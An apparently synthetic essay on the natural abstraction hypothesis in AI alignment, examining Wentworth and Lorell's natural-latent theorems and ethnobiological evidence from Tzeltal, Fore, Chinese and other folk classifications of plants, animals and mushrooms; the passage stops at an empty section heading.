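# Folk Biology, Kinship and Social Categories as Evidence on Whether Different Minds Share Concepts

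## The natural abstraction hypothesis and what folk categories could tell us about it

Folk biology is people's everyday knowledge of plants and animals without scientific training, including which ones belong together, what to call them, and what to expect of one after meeting another. Ethnobiologists have studied it for more than a century and often find that a community's folk taxonomy, its system of named groups, some nested inside others, matches the species and genera of scientific biology rather well. Categories for relatives, social groups and persons seem to vary more between societies.

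The contrast bears on a question in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. An AI system might learn some care for humans from human text and pictures, but its concepts might not match what people mean by "human", "harm", "family" and "consent". These are groupings that people impose on a very complicated world, and another kind of mind might group the same world differently. A system that protected something that only partly overlaps with what people call a human being could do a lot of damage while working exactly as its training had shaped it.

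Nobody can yet survey a wide range of alien minds, but anthropologists have surveyed many human communities, many of which developed their vocabularies with little or no contact with each other. Where those communities share a concept, the structure of the world is one possible explanation.

### One set of concepts or a limited menu

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that a wide range of minds in the same environment will converge on largely the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth introduced the term, and his *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) divides the hypothesis into three sub-claims. "Abstractability" means that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself. A gear contains an enormous number of moving atoms, but predicting how the gearbox behaves requires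 only one number, the gear's angle of rotation. "Human-compatibility" means that these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and speech. "Convergence" means that many different cognitive architectures learn roughly the same summaries. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023), a review of the research programme, summarises the hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

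Wentworth's interest in this comes from alignment. People care about trees, cars and other humans, and hardly anyone cares directly about the quantum state of the universe. If AI systems learn the same high-level concepts, then someone can point an AI system at the things people care about. (Whether human values are themselves a natural abstraction is a separate and disputed matter.)

A summary is not natural just because somebody can define it. A contributor to *Natural abstractions are observer dependent* borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the point in America with half the population on one side and half on the other. Anyone can compute this point, but the contributor objects that it does not carve the world at its joints, and says natural abstractions should track the parts of the world that strongly influence the rest.

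In a comment under *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Maxwell divided the hypothesis into a weaker and a stronger version. The weaker "useful abstraction hypothesis" is that compact summaries work. For example, a dozen or so variables, out of billions that might have mattered, are enough to predict the speed of a sled. The stronger "unique abstraction hypothesis" adds that there is one natural set of summaries, so people and AI systems end up with the same set. Maxwell accepts the useful version but thinks the unique version is more or less false, because different languages, academic fields and even rival schools within one field produce different abstractions, although human brains are nearly identical. He still sees hope for alignment in the useful version, because a broad enough collection of useful abstractions learned by an AI system would probably include the human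 ones, and the collection might be small enough to search.

Another commenter in the same thread gave a good example in support of Maxwell's side. Traditional Polynesian navigators steer between two islands by imagining a third and tracking its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought the third island was an emergency refuge, but it can't be, because it is sometimes wholly imaginary. The navigators had great trouble with bird's-eye maps, even though both groups sailed the same sort of ocean.

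In that thread, a commenter doubted that "justice" was as natural as "trees". Wentworth replied that the available abstractions form a roughly discrete set. A mind's needs and surroundings determine which of them it picks up, so islanders near the equator may never form the concept of snow. But he denies that there are other concepts arbitrarily close to snow and yet different from it. He points out that people can work out what someone else means by a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if the candidate meanings formed a continuum.

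Anthropological evidence can help test both versions. If the unique version is right, two communities that live among the same birds should name the same groups of birds. If the menu version is right, one community may lack a category that the other has, or may split a group more finely, but their boundaries should rarely cut across each other by small and arbitrary amounts.

### Natural latents

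The most careful attempt to say when two minds must have translatable concepts is a theorem in probability theory from *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025). It considers two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The two models make identical predictions about some observables, the things both agents can see. Each model also posits latent variables, hidden quantities that explain why the observables are correlated. The theorem treats these latents as the agents' concepts.

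Two minds can agree about what they observe and still use different latent variables to explain it. Wentworth and Lorell take this point from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, and *Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies it to neural networks. An image model might have nearly the same idea of what photographs look like as a human does, but organise that idea completely differently inside.

To get further, divide the observables into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and put two conditions on a latent Λ.

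- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent of each other once Λ is known. Whatever the two parts have in common passes through Λ.
- Redundancy: each part alone is enough to work out Λ. In the approximate version, H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for each part, where H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty that remains, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. A thermometer gives the same reading in any sizeable chunk of the gas, so temperature is redundant across chunks. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motion of the molecules in one chunk doesn't help predict the motion in a distant chunk, so temperature also mediates between them.

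The central theorem is that a mediator determines anything redundantly represented. To prove the exact case, let M be any mediator and R any variable that can be read off X₁ alone and also off X₂ alone. X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so the copies of R read from each are too. But the copies are always equal, so R is independent of itself given M. A variable independent of itself must be constant, so M determines R. In the approximate case, the uncertainty about R that remains given M is at most ε_med + 2ε_red, where ε_med is the error in mediation and ε_red is the error in redundancy.

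Let R be Alice's natural latent and M be any latent Bob uses. If M accounts for the dependence between the two parts, it determines R. If M is also natural, each determines the other, and the two are the same concept up to relabelling. Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse, that among latents that mediate, only natural ones are determined by every mediating latent Bob might choose. Bob could choose X₁ or X₂ itself, since each trivially mediates, so a latent with this guarantee must be recoverable from each part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

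### Two species of bird

Suppose two equally common species of bird live in a forest. An observer who has seen nothing faces 1 bit of uncertainty about which species the next bird belongs to. If plumage alone identifies the species 99% of the time, the uncertainty left after a look at the plumage is

−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08 bits.

If plumage is right only 70% of the time, about 0.88 of the original 1 bit remains, and the look was nearly useless.

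Suppose song is the other part of the observables and is exactly as reliable as plumage, and Alice's concept is the species. If both markers are 99% reliable, the theorem implies that any concept Bob uses to explain fully why these plumages go with these songs will leave at most 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 bits of uncertainty about the species. This strong bound holds whatever kind of brain Bob has, and even if he has none. If both markers are 70% reliable, the bound is 1.76 bits, which is more than the one bit of uncertainty there was to begin with, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

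Several weak markers may still be informative when combined. Wentworth and Lorell give a similar example with a loaded die. One roll gives little information about the bias, but the first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of it, so it is useful to treat each half as one observable. Species differ in beak, leg, egg, nest, gait and call, and two large bundles of such traits may each identify the species even where no single trait does.

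Mediation raises a different difficulty, because traits also vary together within a species. If the males of both species are bright and loud, and the females dull and quiet, then bright feathers predict a loud song even when the species is known, so species no longer mediates between plumage and song. If the sexes are also equally common and each trait reveals the sex, plumage and song still share one bit of information once the species is known. Age causes the same problem where young birds differ from adults in several ways. In this forest, the variable that meets both conditions is species together with sex, which has four values. If Bob's concept distinguishes all four groups and Alice's distinguishes only the species, translation works only from his concept to hers. By this standard, a community that had separate names for cocks and hens, and no word that covered both, would be making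 no mistake.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem requires the agents to agree on predictions about the observables and on some way of dividing the observables into parts. It also requires Bob's latent to mediate between the parts, so it does not cover a mind whose latent leaves much of the correlation between plumage and song unexplained. The theorem does not guarantee that a natural latent exists. An exact one exists only when the two parts obey some strict constraint and are independent given its value.

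The theorems require the two agents to agree in their predictions, and a tiny disagreement can break the result. Wentworth and Lorell themselves gave a counterexample in *Natural latents are not robust to tiny mixtures*. Take a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, the other is almost sure that the output is unrelated to the input, and each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰. By a standard measure (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), their predictions are only about 50 bits apart. Yet the first agent's natural latent contains a million bits, and the second's contains none. Commenters replied that two minds with largely similar experience would probably not differ in this way, which seems fair for people looking at birds. When readers raised the problem under the forum version of *Natural Latents*, the reply was that the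 theorems are still not robust on the agreement condition, although a variant built on Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, is.

The same forum post leaves open whether a strict natural latent exists whenever a looser, partly random one does. Wentworth and Lorell had believed so, but the proof had a fatal flaw. It is therefore unclear how often the strict kind, the only kind the 2025 theorems cover, occurs in systems as messy as a forest or a village.

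The assumption about shared observables matters most for social categories. A child in Guatemala and a child in Michigan can both look at a dog and see much the same thing, but they grow up among relatives who marry, inherit and owe each other favours under different local rules. A good model of one place will not fit the other. If the children's kinship categories differ, this does not contradict the theorem, because it assumes that Alice and Bob have the same data, and the children do not. Nor does the difference show that minds are free to invent whatever kinship categories they like. A kinship category may be more like snow, a category that anyone would form after living where it applies.

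### Berlin's ranks and the convergence gradient

Folk taxonomies are the best place to begin testing any of this, because fieldworkers can check them against an independent classification made by scientists. The anthropologist Brent Berlin gave their levels the names that most researchers use. Atran (1998), in *Folk biology and the anthropology of science*, sets out Berlin's five ranks, and one oak can illustrate them all:

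| Rank | Example |
|---|---|
| Kingdom | plant |
| Life form | tree |
| Generic | oak |
| Specific | white oak |
| Varietal | swamp white oak |

The generic rank is the core of the system and contains by far the most groups. In small-scale societies, people tend to name folk generics most often and learn them most easily. (Atran prefers the term "generic species", since most people don't need the biologist's distinction between a genus and a species, and a conspicuous genus often has only one species in any one locality.) Most folk generics belong to a life form, but some stand alone, often because the organism has a special place in the culture. Maize stands alone for the Maya, as does the cassowary, a large flightless bird, for the Karam of New Guinea.

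Folk generics often correspond to scientific genera or species, at least among the organisms people notice most readily, such as large vertebrates and flowering plants. The fit is looser for other organisms. "Vulture" covers the local part of a scientific family, "bat" covers an order, and folk generics for invertebrates can be broader still. Culture has more influence below the generic rank. The Itza' Maya of Guatemala distinguish red mahogany from white mahogany, although the red wood looks no redder than the white. They prefer the red wood for its deeper grain. Atran suspects that the names come from the winds. Lowland Maya tradition associates red with the true east wind, which brings rain, and white with the false north wind, which brings deception. So even within biology, agreement varies by rank and by type of organism.

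The convergence gradient is the claim that cultures agree most in how they categorize physical and living kinds and least in how they categorize social ones. Atran makes a similar claim, that folk taxonomies are less arbitrary and vary less across cultures than the ways people assemble cosmologies, materials or social groups.

Atran lists materials among the variable categories even though they are physical, which is awkward for the view that categories simply become more variable from the physical to the social. He contrasts living kinds with everything else, as one would expect from someone who thinks humans have a special mental faculty for plants and animals. It is not obvious that we would see this contrast if the structure of the physical world alone determined which categories people share. The experiments he summarises alongside the claim also cover only plants and animals, so the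 claim that social categories vary more needs separate evidence.

### The inference to be tested

The argument from folk categories to AI systems has three steps.

1. The convergence gradient exists. People in different societies agree more about which things are oaks or ducks than about who counts as a cousin, a member of the group or a person.
2. The gradient reflects how far the world fixes each concept. People agree about ducks because ducks come in a bundle that almost any learner would find, and they disagree about cousins because the world leaves more of that choice open.
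3. The gradient therefore predicts which concepts AI systems will share with humans. They will have our concepts of physical and living kinds, and will be least reliable on the socially loaded concepts that care for humans requires.

The measurement in Step 1 is harder than it sounds. Researchers can score a community's bird names against biological classification, but they have no agreed list of true categories to score its social groups against. They can still measure how closely two communities agree, but they then need a scale for comparing disagreement about cousins with disagreement about ducks.

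The shared-observer explanation is a serious rival to step 2. It holds that human classifications agree because humans share senses and brains. Atran himself credits "habits of mind", which natural selection may have fitted in part to recurrent features of the world. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) raises a more general form of the worry by comparing concepts to body shapes. Sharks and dolphins look alike because both need to move fast through water. But the shape also depends on having a spine, and squid hunt in the same water with a quite different body. On this view, concepts converge when learners face similar data and pressures, and agreement among similar learners does not show whether it comes from the world or from the learners.

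One reply in the comments there was that the two views hardly differ if the pressures are universal, such as the need to predict well with limited time and memory. Whether they are universal is probably the main question. If the pressures that gave people the concept of an oak apply to any predictor, agreement among human communities is good evidence about AI systems. If they depend on primate eyes, or on a childhood spent at human scale, finding the concept in a hundred societies is little more evidence about AI systems than finding it in one.

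Step 3 would be in doubt even if step 2 were secure, because AI systems learn largely from what people have written, drawn and photographed, rather than by observing the world directly as a newly arrived naturalist would. Maxwell noted that training a system to predict English captions for pictures strongly favours learning English-language categories, whether or not they are natural. Wentworth agreed with a related point: a concept that starts out arbitrary can become natural once enough influential agents act on it, because predicting those agents then requires the concept. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* likewise predicts that aliens who studied Earth, or trained on human data, would learn the concepts of apples and chairs, and also those of money, smiles and promises. Shared data might therefore flatten the gradient, so that AI systems acquire "cousin" about as readily as "duck".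 According to the essay, however, such agreement could hold in ordinary cases but fail once a powerful system optimises hard for what the concept seems to refer to.

Direct evidence from AI models is unsettled. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that in a few studies more powerful models seemed to have more similar internal representations than weaker ones. Wentworth and Lorell cite a related 2024 paper by Huh and colleagues as a sign that neural networks largely converge. EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* describes how a team at the university re-examined the idea, asked what the similarity scores meant, and found that the results were more complicated. Most of these comparisons are also between AI models, and two models could have exactly the same concept of a person without sharing ours.

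## Names for plants, animals and mushrooms among the Fore and the Tzeltal Maya

The evidence that folk categories match scientific ones comes mostly from lists of names. An ethnobiologist collects a community's words for plants or animals, works out which organisms each word covers, and counts how many match a group that biologists recognise. Two of the best-known cases are the Fore of Papua New Guinea and the Tzeltal Maya of Chiapas, in southern Mexico. Their scores depend a lot on how the researchers compiled the list and what they counted as a match, so they don't measure a single quantity.

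### Building a name inventory

A researcher can collect words quickly by pointing at plants and asking "What is this?", but each word could mean several things. In an example from Hunn and Brown's *Linguistic Ethnobiology* (2011), a speaker of Zapotec, another Mexican language, is asked about a tall prickly-pear cactus and answers *yag-biaa-nquits*. The word might mean cactus, prickly pear, tree or thorny plant. The researcher has to ask further questions to establish that it names one domesticated hybrid, the white prickly pear.

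The fieldworker also has to separate names from descriptions. An indigo bunting is a blue bird but not a bluebird, and English speakers mark the difference by stress. Zapotec speakers don't, so "yellow flower" may be the name of one species or a remark about any yellow flower. Two names for the same organism shouldn't count as two categories. Some categories have no name. Many English speakers feel that dogs, wolves and coyotes belong together but have no everyday word for the group. Researchers look for these "covert" categories by asking people to sort names written on cards into piles.

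Hunn (1975), in *The Tenejapa Tzeltal Version of the Animal Kingdom*, describes nine months of such work in a Tzeltal community of at least 10,000 people. Each data point paired a Tzeltal speaker's name for an individual animal with the Latin name Hunn used for it. He was a birdwatcher and could identify most of the birds himself. He saw the large mammals at a zoo, and specialists later identified the smaller creatures he had collected, including nearly 1,000 invertebrates.

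Hunn got most of his information from six people, with supporting evidence from no more than seventy. They often disagreed, so he described the knowledge of an "omniscient informant", an imaginary resident who has lived in every part of the community and pays as much attention to animals as its most attentive member. Every real informant distinguished at least two kinds of robin, usually a "yellow robin" of the lowlands and a "thorn robin" of the highlands. Some added a black robin or a red one. Near the end of his stay, Hunn netted a fifth species, which his main informant could only call "robin" but someone who lived nearby called the grey robin. The omniscient informant therefore knows five robins, more than any real person did.

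Hunn argues that any resident with enough experience of all five species would tell them apart, which seems reasonable for robins. But the method keeps the finest distinctions that anybody makes, so the composite probably looks more like a field guide than any one person's knowledge does. It may also include far more names than most members of the community know. *Folkbiology in endangered languages* (Stringer, 2024) cites a study of 6,190 high school students in Papua New Guinea that found a severe loss of bird names in a single generation, closely correlated with the shift to other languages.

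### How the scoring rule changes the percentage

A folk name may correspond one-to-one with a scientific group, covering exactly its local members, or it may cover several species. Several names may also divide a single species, as dog breed names do in English. To turn these outcomes into a percentage, a researcher has to choose which folk rank to score, which scientific ranks count as a match, and whether to count names or species.

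Six generics from Hunn's inventory show how much these choices matter: turkey, king vulture, black vulture, turkey vulture, robin and dog. "Turkey" and the three vulture names each cover one species. "Robin" covers five species of one genus, each with its own more specific name. "Dog" covers one species, which Tzeltal speakers divide into the true dog, the Ladino (non-Indian) dog and the police dog.

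| Scoring rule | What matches | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Each generic must match one species | All but robin | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Each generic may match a scientific group of any rank | All six | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Each smallest named group must match one species | Turkey, three vultures and five robins, but not the three dogs | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Each species must have a generic name to itself | Turkey, three vultures and dog, but not the five robins | 5 of 10 (50%) |

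The score ranges from 50% to 100% across the rows, though Tzeltal speakers' knowledge of these animals is the same in each. The rule that allows any rank is especially lenient, because biologists recognise groups at many ranks, which gives a broad folk name many chances to match one.

All four rules also count a near miss as a complete failure. The Tzeltal category of small rodents contains rats and mice but also shrews, which are not rodents, so it scores zero, the same as a category of unrelated animals. Hunn developed a graded measure for such cases, and the Tzeltal mammal categories scored 0.07 on it, where 0 is perfect correspondence and 1 is the worst possible.

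### The Fore and Tzeltal results

The philosopher Ludwig reports in *Indigenous and Scientific Kinds* that Jared Diamond's 1966 study of the Fore found that 85% of 110 local bird categories, or about 93, corresponded perfectly to scientific taxa.

Luck can't explain a score like this. There are 115,975 ways to divide just ten species into groups, so two communities that drew their boundaries at random would almost never agree about ten birds, let alone a hundred. Something constrains how people group birds, but it needn't be the birds alone. Ludwig also retells a demonstration by Berlin, whose students sorted a heap of museum skins of brightly coloured Amazonian birds. Their piles closely matched one another's, those of ornithologists, and those of the Huambisa and Aguaruna of northern Peru. The students didn't need to know anything about life in Peru, but they had human eyes, and a dead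 skin offers little except what eyes can see, so the shared-observer explanation fits the result well.

Ludwig cites a 1974 finding by Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven that 61% of Tzeltal plant generics corresponded to scientific species. (Hunn's article on Tzeltal animals also contains a 61%, but that is the share of animal categories that are generics, 342 of 563.) For Tzeltal animals, Ludwig reports that Hunn found one-to-one correspondence for 44% to 92% of generics, depending on adjustments of method. Elsewhere in the article he identifies the 92% as the figure for vertebrates. So some of the spread probably comes from leaving out insects, worms and spiders, which changes what is being studied as well as how it is scored.

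The 85% for Fore birds and the 61% for Tzeltal plants aren't directly comparable, because the first counts matches with scientific taxa and the second counts matches with species. In the small example above, that difference alone changed the result by 17 percentage points, so the figures can't show that people agree with biologists more about birds than about plants. Comparing results within one study is safer. In Hunn's study, vertebrates are at the top of the range, which fits Atran's observation that folk generics match best for the organisms people notice most readily.

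Even a perfect score would only show that the names apply to the same organisms. Stringer describes the Ilongot of the northern Philippines, who call orchids by the name of certain spirits and call the various kinds "their thighs", "their fingernails" and "their thumbs". In one cure, the patient sits under a blanket with a steaming pot of plants, including orchids, so that the assembled body of the spirit can enter and lift the sickness. An Ilongot healer and a botanist might classify every orchid the same way and still expect very different things of them.

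### Mushrooms

Tzeltal classification matches biological classification much less well for mushrooms. According to Ludwig, who draws on later fieldwork by Aaron Lampman and others, Tzeltal speakers divide large fungi into two life forms: fleshy mushrooms that grow on the ground, and mushrooms that grow on trees or rotting wood. Some of the most conspicuous generics correspond neatly to one scientific genus or family, but others do not.

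- *K'an chay* covers chanterelles, milk caps and hedgehog mushrooms, a very mixed group by scientific standards. (*K'an* means "yellow" in the Tzeltal names for robins, so colour may have something to do with it.)
- *Bol lu'* is a catch-all for mushrooms that are inedible, poisonous or unknown.
- *Tsa' wakax* covers small, brownish, short-lived mushrooms with gills and thin stalks that grow in grassland between June and October. It matches no scientific group.

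Ludwig chose these examples because they diverge, so we can't infer from them how common divergence is among Tzeltal mushroom names. But they show that it happens at the generic rank, where folk and scientific categories are supposed to agree best. One possible reason is that observers have less evidence for classifying a mushroom. It is only the fruiting body of a fungus, often above ground for just a few days, and has no song, nest or gait to check against its appearance.

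### Words for "animal" in southwest China

People also disagree about the broadest categories in their taxonomies. Hong (2023), in *The Evolution of Inclusive Folk-Biological Labels and the Cultural Maintenance of Meaning*, studied 23 ethnolinguistic groups in southwest China. He showed 10 to 25 people in each community pictures of local animals and asked whether the broadest animal word in their language applied to each one.

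Everyone agreed on the generic names, but in every language except Mandarin people disagreed, in a consistent pattern, about which animals the broad word covered. In one Yi community, 42% applied the word *nibuhibu* to all the animals, 33% to mammals and birds but not to bugs and worms, and 25% to mammals only, so everyone who included the bugs also included the birds.

Hunn had found much the same thing among the Tzeltal. Their broadest word, *chanbalam*, literally "snake-jaguar", most often means something like "mammal". Only 8 of 23 informants used it for all animals except humans, and others used it for some range in between. Yet Tzeltal speakers have a counting word that they use for all animals except humans, and for nothing else, so they seem to have the concept without a settled name for it. Hong likewise thinks that the label varies but the underlying concept of an animal is probably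 universal.

Hong argues that schools and churches keep the broad labels stable. Villagers often talk about bears or spiders but rarely about what bears and spiders have in common, so children have few chances to work out the widest meaning of a word unless they hear it in a biology lesson or a creation story. Many people said they had learned *dongwu*, the Mandarin word for "animal", at school. Missionaries to the Lisu people made up a term for all animals that literally means "all kinds of meat". In strongly Christian Fugong, 18 of the 22 people Hong asked knew the term, and 14 of them gave it the full meaning. In a less religious Lisu town about 130 kilometres away, 2 of 18 knew it.

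The Lisu comparison shows that an institution can spread a label, but not that labels need institutions, because we would expect people to know a missionary word where there are more churches. Hong's statistical analysis doesn't settle the matter either. Its variable for religious or educational influence marks out only two groups, Mandarin speakers and the Fugong Lisu, so it can't separate the effects of church and school from anything else that sets those groups apart. An individual's years of schooling made no detectable difference.

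The history of Chinese is better evidence. In a text from the second century BC, *chong* covers feathered, furred, shelled, scaly and bare-skinned creatures. By the end of the eighth century AD, it meant almost exclusively bugs and worms. *Dongwu* originally meant "thing that moves", and in 1864 the translators of a book on international law used it for movable property. Japanese scholars translating Western science in the 1870s gave it its modern sense, "animal", and new textbooks brought that sense to China in the early twentieth century.

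Chinese writers went more than a thousand years without a settled word for "animal", although by most standards the category summarizes a great many facts very well. The absence of a word is therefore weak evidence that people lack the concept, and lists of names probably understate how many concepts communities share. But when two educated people agree about what counts as an animal, they may do so partly because of their schooling.

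### Intellectualists and utilitarians

Ethnobiologists have long argued about why people name so many living things. Intellectualists, the best known of whom is Berlin, hold that people mainly recognise groups that stand out in nature, whether or not those groups are useful. Utilitarians hold that practical needs shape the categories. Atran (1999), in *Folkbiology*, describes roughly the same division, but between universalists and relativists.

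Berlin and Hunn changed their minds in opposite directions. In 1966 Berlin and his colleagues expected no necessary correspondence between folk and scientific classification, because they thought folk categories served particular local needs. Ralph Bulmer, who worked in New Guinea, argued the opposite, and by 1974 Berlin agreed that the two kinds of classification were fundamentally alike. Hunn's 1975 article largely supports Berlin, but in 1982 Hunn complained that he and his colleagues had treated the usefulness of folk knowledge as "almost an embarrassment".

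The Tzeltal data support both sides. People in Tenejapa distinguish 158 categories of birds, most of which have no known cultural significance. They live mainly by farming, yet they name 563 categories of animals, compared with 720 of plants. They don't subdivide the turkey or the duck, which they raise, but they divide worms, flies and spiders into many kinds.

Some evidence favors the utilitarian view. The Tzeltal distinguish 42 kinds of ants, bees and wasps but only 8 of butterflies and moths. Hong notes, from Hunn's later work, that they have a detailed set of names for the caterpillars, some of which are edible while others attack crops. Usefulness also seems to preserve names. Hunn and Brown report a comparison of 257 plant species named in both Tzeltal and its sister language Tzotzil, which counted how many of the paired names descend from a single ancestral word.

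| Plants | Pairs with a common ancestor |
|---|---|
| Cultivated | 14 of 16 (88%) |
| Protected | 29 of 36 (81%) |
| Wild and useful | 52 of 115 (45%) |
| Wild and insignificant | 16 of 90 (18%) |

Most of this utilitarian evidence concerns which organisms get names and how long the names last, rather than where one category ends and the next begins. Farmers might name caterpillars because they damage crops and still group them just as an entomologist would. This fits the "menu" version of the natural abstraction hypothesis.

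*Bol lu'* fits less easily, because its boundary depends on people's interests. Intellectualists can reply that it belongs to a special-purpose classification. Atran explains that universalists accept any number of these, such as edible and inedible, and claim universality only for the one general-purpose taxonomy that supports the widest range of inferences about living things. The distinction is fair, but it becomes an excuse if researchers call a category special-purpose only after it has failed to match. Relativists also find cultural influence in taxonomies that look general-purpose. The people of New Guinea who classify the cassowary separately from birds do so partly because it looks unlike birds and partly because it is a ritually prized quarry.

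### Three explanations that Ludwig rejects

Ludwig thinks that both the matches and the mismatches need explaining, and that three simple accounts each fail to explain one or the other.

Universalist realism holds that folk and scientific names refer to the same natural kinds, groups that exist whatever anyone thinks about them. On this account, a villager with false beliefs about tigers can still refer to them, just as people can refer to Shakespeare while being badly wrong about him. This works for jaguars, which Maya speakers and zoologists both pick out as one kind, but not for *k'an chay*, since no scientific group has the same members. A Tzeltal speaker who uses the word isn't making a mistake about some kind that mycologists understand better.

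Revisionists keep the idea of natural kinds and hold that folk categories which diverge from science fail to capture them, usually because those categories serve some local purpose. This seems right for *bol lu'*, but many divergent categories support a wide range of inferences. For example, some communities class bats with birds, and the two groups share wings, light bones, a fast metabolism, similar predators and a role in spreading seeds.

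Conventionalism abandons natural kinds and explains classifications only by the interests of the people who make them. On this view, folk and scientific categories agree where those interests overlap, just as two stamp collectors will produce similar albums if both sort by country and date. Ludwig replies with an imaginary taxonomist who cares only about how likely an animal is to attack and how to behave on meeting it. This taxonomist shares no criterion with the zoologist but would arguably still form a category containing exactly the jaguars.

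This reply is weaker than it looks, because someone who sorted animals only by danger might put jaguars with venomous snakes, much as *bol lu'* includes both poisonous mushrooms and merely unpleasant ones. Such a person would be grouping animals by how to behave around them, and would have a category of jaguars alone only if the right response to a jaguar differed from the right response to a puma. Ludwig's better evidence is the 92% figure for Tzeltal vertebrates. Tzeltal speakers and zoologists attend to some of the same traits, but zoologists also use genes and ancestry, so their criteria overlap much less than their categories do.

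### Stable property clusters

Ludwig's own explanation starts from the philosopher Matthew Slater's idea of a stable property cluster, a set of properties in which having some reliably indicates having the rest. Slater compares it to a clique of friends. If three of the five are at the mall, the other two are probably there as well. In symbols, let Φ be the whole cluster and Φ₁, Φ₂ and so on be parts of it. The cluster is stable if, for many of the parts,

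P(Φ | Φᵢ) is high

across the circumstances that matter to the people using the category. A hunter who goes by tracks and behaviour and a zoologist who goes by anatomy and genes will then pick out the same animals, even if neither knows what the other is looking at.

This is close to the redundancy condition for natural latents, but Ludwig requires nothing like mediation. So his clusters explain why different observers can converge on a category, but they don't single out which one, since jaguars, cats and mammals all form stable clusters.

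The account leaves room for several kinds of mismatch, and Ludwig illustrates it with five categories.

| Category | Cluster | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jaguar | Stable across Maya and scientific settings, and of interest in both | Match |
| *Sunai pul*, a grass named by the Irula of southern India | Real, but scientists had not noticed it | Mismatch until scientists caught up |
| Bats with birds | Probably real and widespread, but zoologists do not classify by it | Mismatch |
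| *Tsa' wakax* | Probably stable in highland Chiapas but not elsewhere | Mismatch |
| *Bol lu'* | None | Mismatch |

He borrows Laura Franklin-Hall's term "bottlenecks" for categories like the jaguar, which serve a wide range of inquirers with different aims and abilities.

### Does the account predict anything?

As it stands, the account can accommodate almost any result. If a folk category matches a scientific one, there is a stable cluster that interests both sides. If it doesn't match, the cluster is missing or holds only locally, or one side hasn't noticed it or doesn't care about it. Ludwig also accepts that researchers choose the range of inquirers to suit their comparison, so even *tsa' wakax* could count as a bottleneck among the Highland Maya. Animals, for example, surely form a stable cluster, and people everywhere seem to recognise it, yet there isn't always a broad word for "animal".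 Villagers may lack the word because they don't find the cluster relevant, but the main evidence that they don't is the missing word.

The grass comes closest to a successful prediction. Scientists recognised seven species of the genus *Tripogon* in the Western Ghats of India, and the Irula recognised eight kinds. DNA testing then showed that the extra one, *sunai pul*, was a separate species. Someone who believed that folk categories usually track real clusters would have correctly predicted this result. But it is one case, and people are more likely to write about folk distinctions that DNA confirms than about those it does not. A fair test would take every kind that a community distinguishes and scientists don't, and report how many DNA testing confirms.

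Researchers could test the account by measuring the clusters before looking at the names. They could record the traits of all the birds and mushrooms in one area, calculate how well some traits predict the others, and then check whether folk and scientific categories agree most where the traits predict each other best. The higher scores for vertebrates suggest that they would, but nobody in these studies measured the clusters beforehand. Researchers would also have to ask people what they wanted to know about the organisms before seeing how those people grouped them. Otherwise, researchers could explain away any mismatch by saying that the distinction wasn't relevant to the people they studied.

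A smaller test could usefully compare *bol lu'* with *tsa' wakax*. If Ludwig is right, a Tzeltal speaker who learns something new about one *tsa' wakax*, such as that a certain beetle eats it, should expect the same of others, but should not generalise this way from one *bol lu'* to another. Brown colour, a thin stalk and a grassland habitat should also predict the rest of the *tsa' wakax* traits well in highland Chiapas but badly elsewhere. Ludwig says only that this is arguably so. Checking it would take a season or two of collecting small brown mushrooms in Chiapas, and then in some other grassland.

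## Three bird vocabularies tested against old and new scientific classifications

The shared-observer explanation was hard to test when biologists classified birds mainly by looking at them, because ornithologists and villagers used much the same evidence. Biologists can now also compare DNA, and they have moved some species to new groups as a result. If folk categories follow real lineages, they should match the new classifications at least as well as the old ones, but if they follow what people can see, they should match the old ones better.

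In *Perceptual Similarity and the Relationship Between Folk and Scientific Bird Classification*, Wilson and Kemp (2024) made this comparison for the bird names of three languages. They favour the shared-observer explanation, which they call "human-centred", over a "world-centred" one. Their results are good evidence that the outward form of birds matters to folk categories. It is less clear whether human perception in particular matters, which we would need to know to predict the concepts of an AI system without human eyes.

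### The birds, the lists and the measurements

The three languages are unrelated: Anindilyakwa from Groote Eylandt in Australia, Tlingit from south-east Alaska, and Zapotec from Oaxaca in Mexico. Anthropologists working with native speakers of each language had already recorded which species each name covers. Wilson and Kemp used only the folk generics. Broader words would probably have matched the scientific classifications less well. For example, Anindilyakwa has no word for "bird", and the nearest one, *wurrajija*, also covers bats and most insects.

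They compared the names with two editions of the Clements checklist, a standard list that arranges the world's birds into genera, families and orders. The 1974 edition rests mainly on visible anatomy and behaviour, while DNA research influenced the 2023 edition. They also used evolutionary trees, which show how closely any two species are related, and averaged across 250 plausible versions of the tree.

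They also needed a measure of how similar two birds look to people. The Anindilyakwa data cover 190 species, or 17,955 pairs, too many to ask people to compare. So they took eleven body measurements from the AVONET database, including body mass, leg and tail length, and the length, width and depth of the beak. Each bird is a point in eleven-dimensional space, and the distance between two points serves as an estimate of how different the birds look.

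The spatial picture comes from Hunn's *Toward a Perceptual Model of Folk Biological Classification* (1976), which proposes that people perceive organisms as points in a space and form categories where the points cluster. A set of organisms can become a category only if every member is more like every other member than like any outsider. The category is more obvious when the gap around it is wide compared with the differences inside it. Shorebirds appear near the Tzeltal community so rarely and irregularly that they form no cluster there, and people name them inconsistently. The model was hard to test because Hunn had no independent way to measure the distances between organisms. The body measurements are an attempt to provide one.

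### Hunn's score for one category

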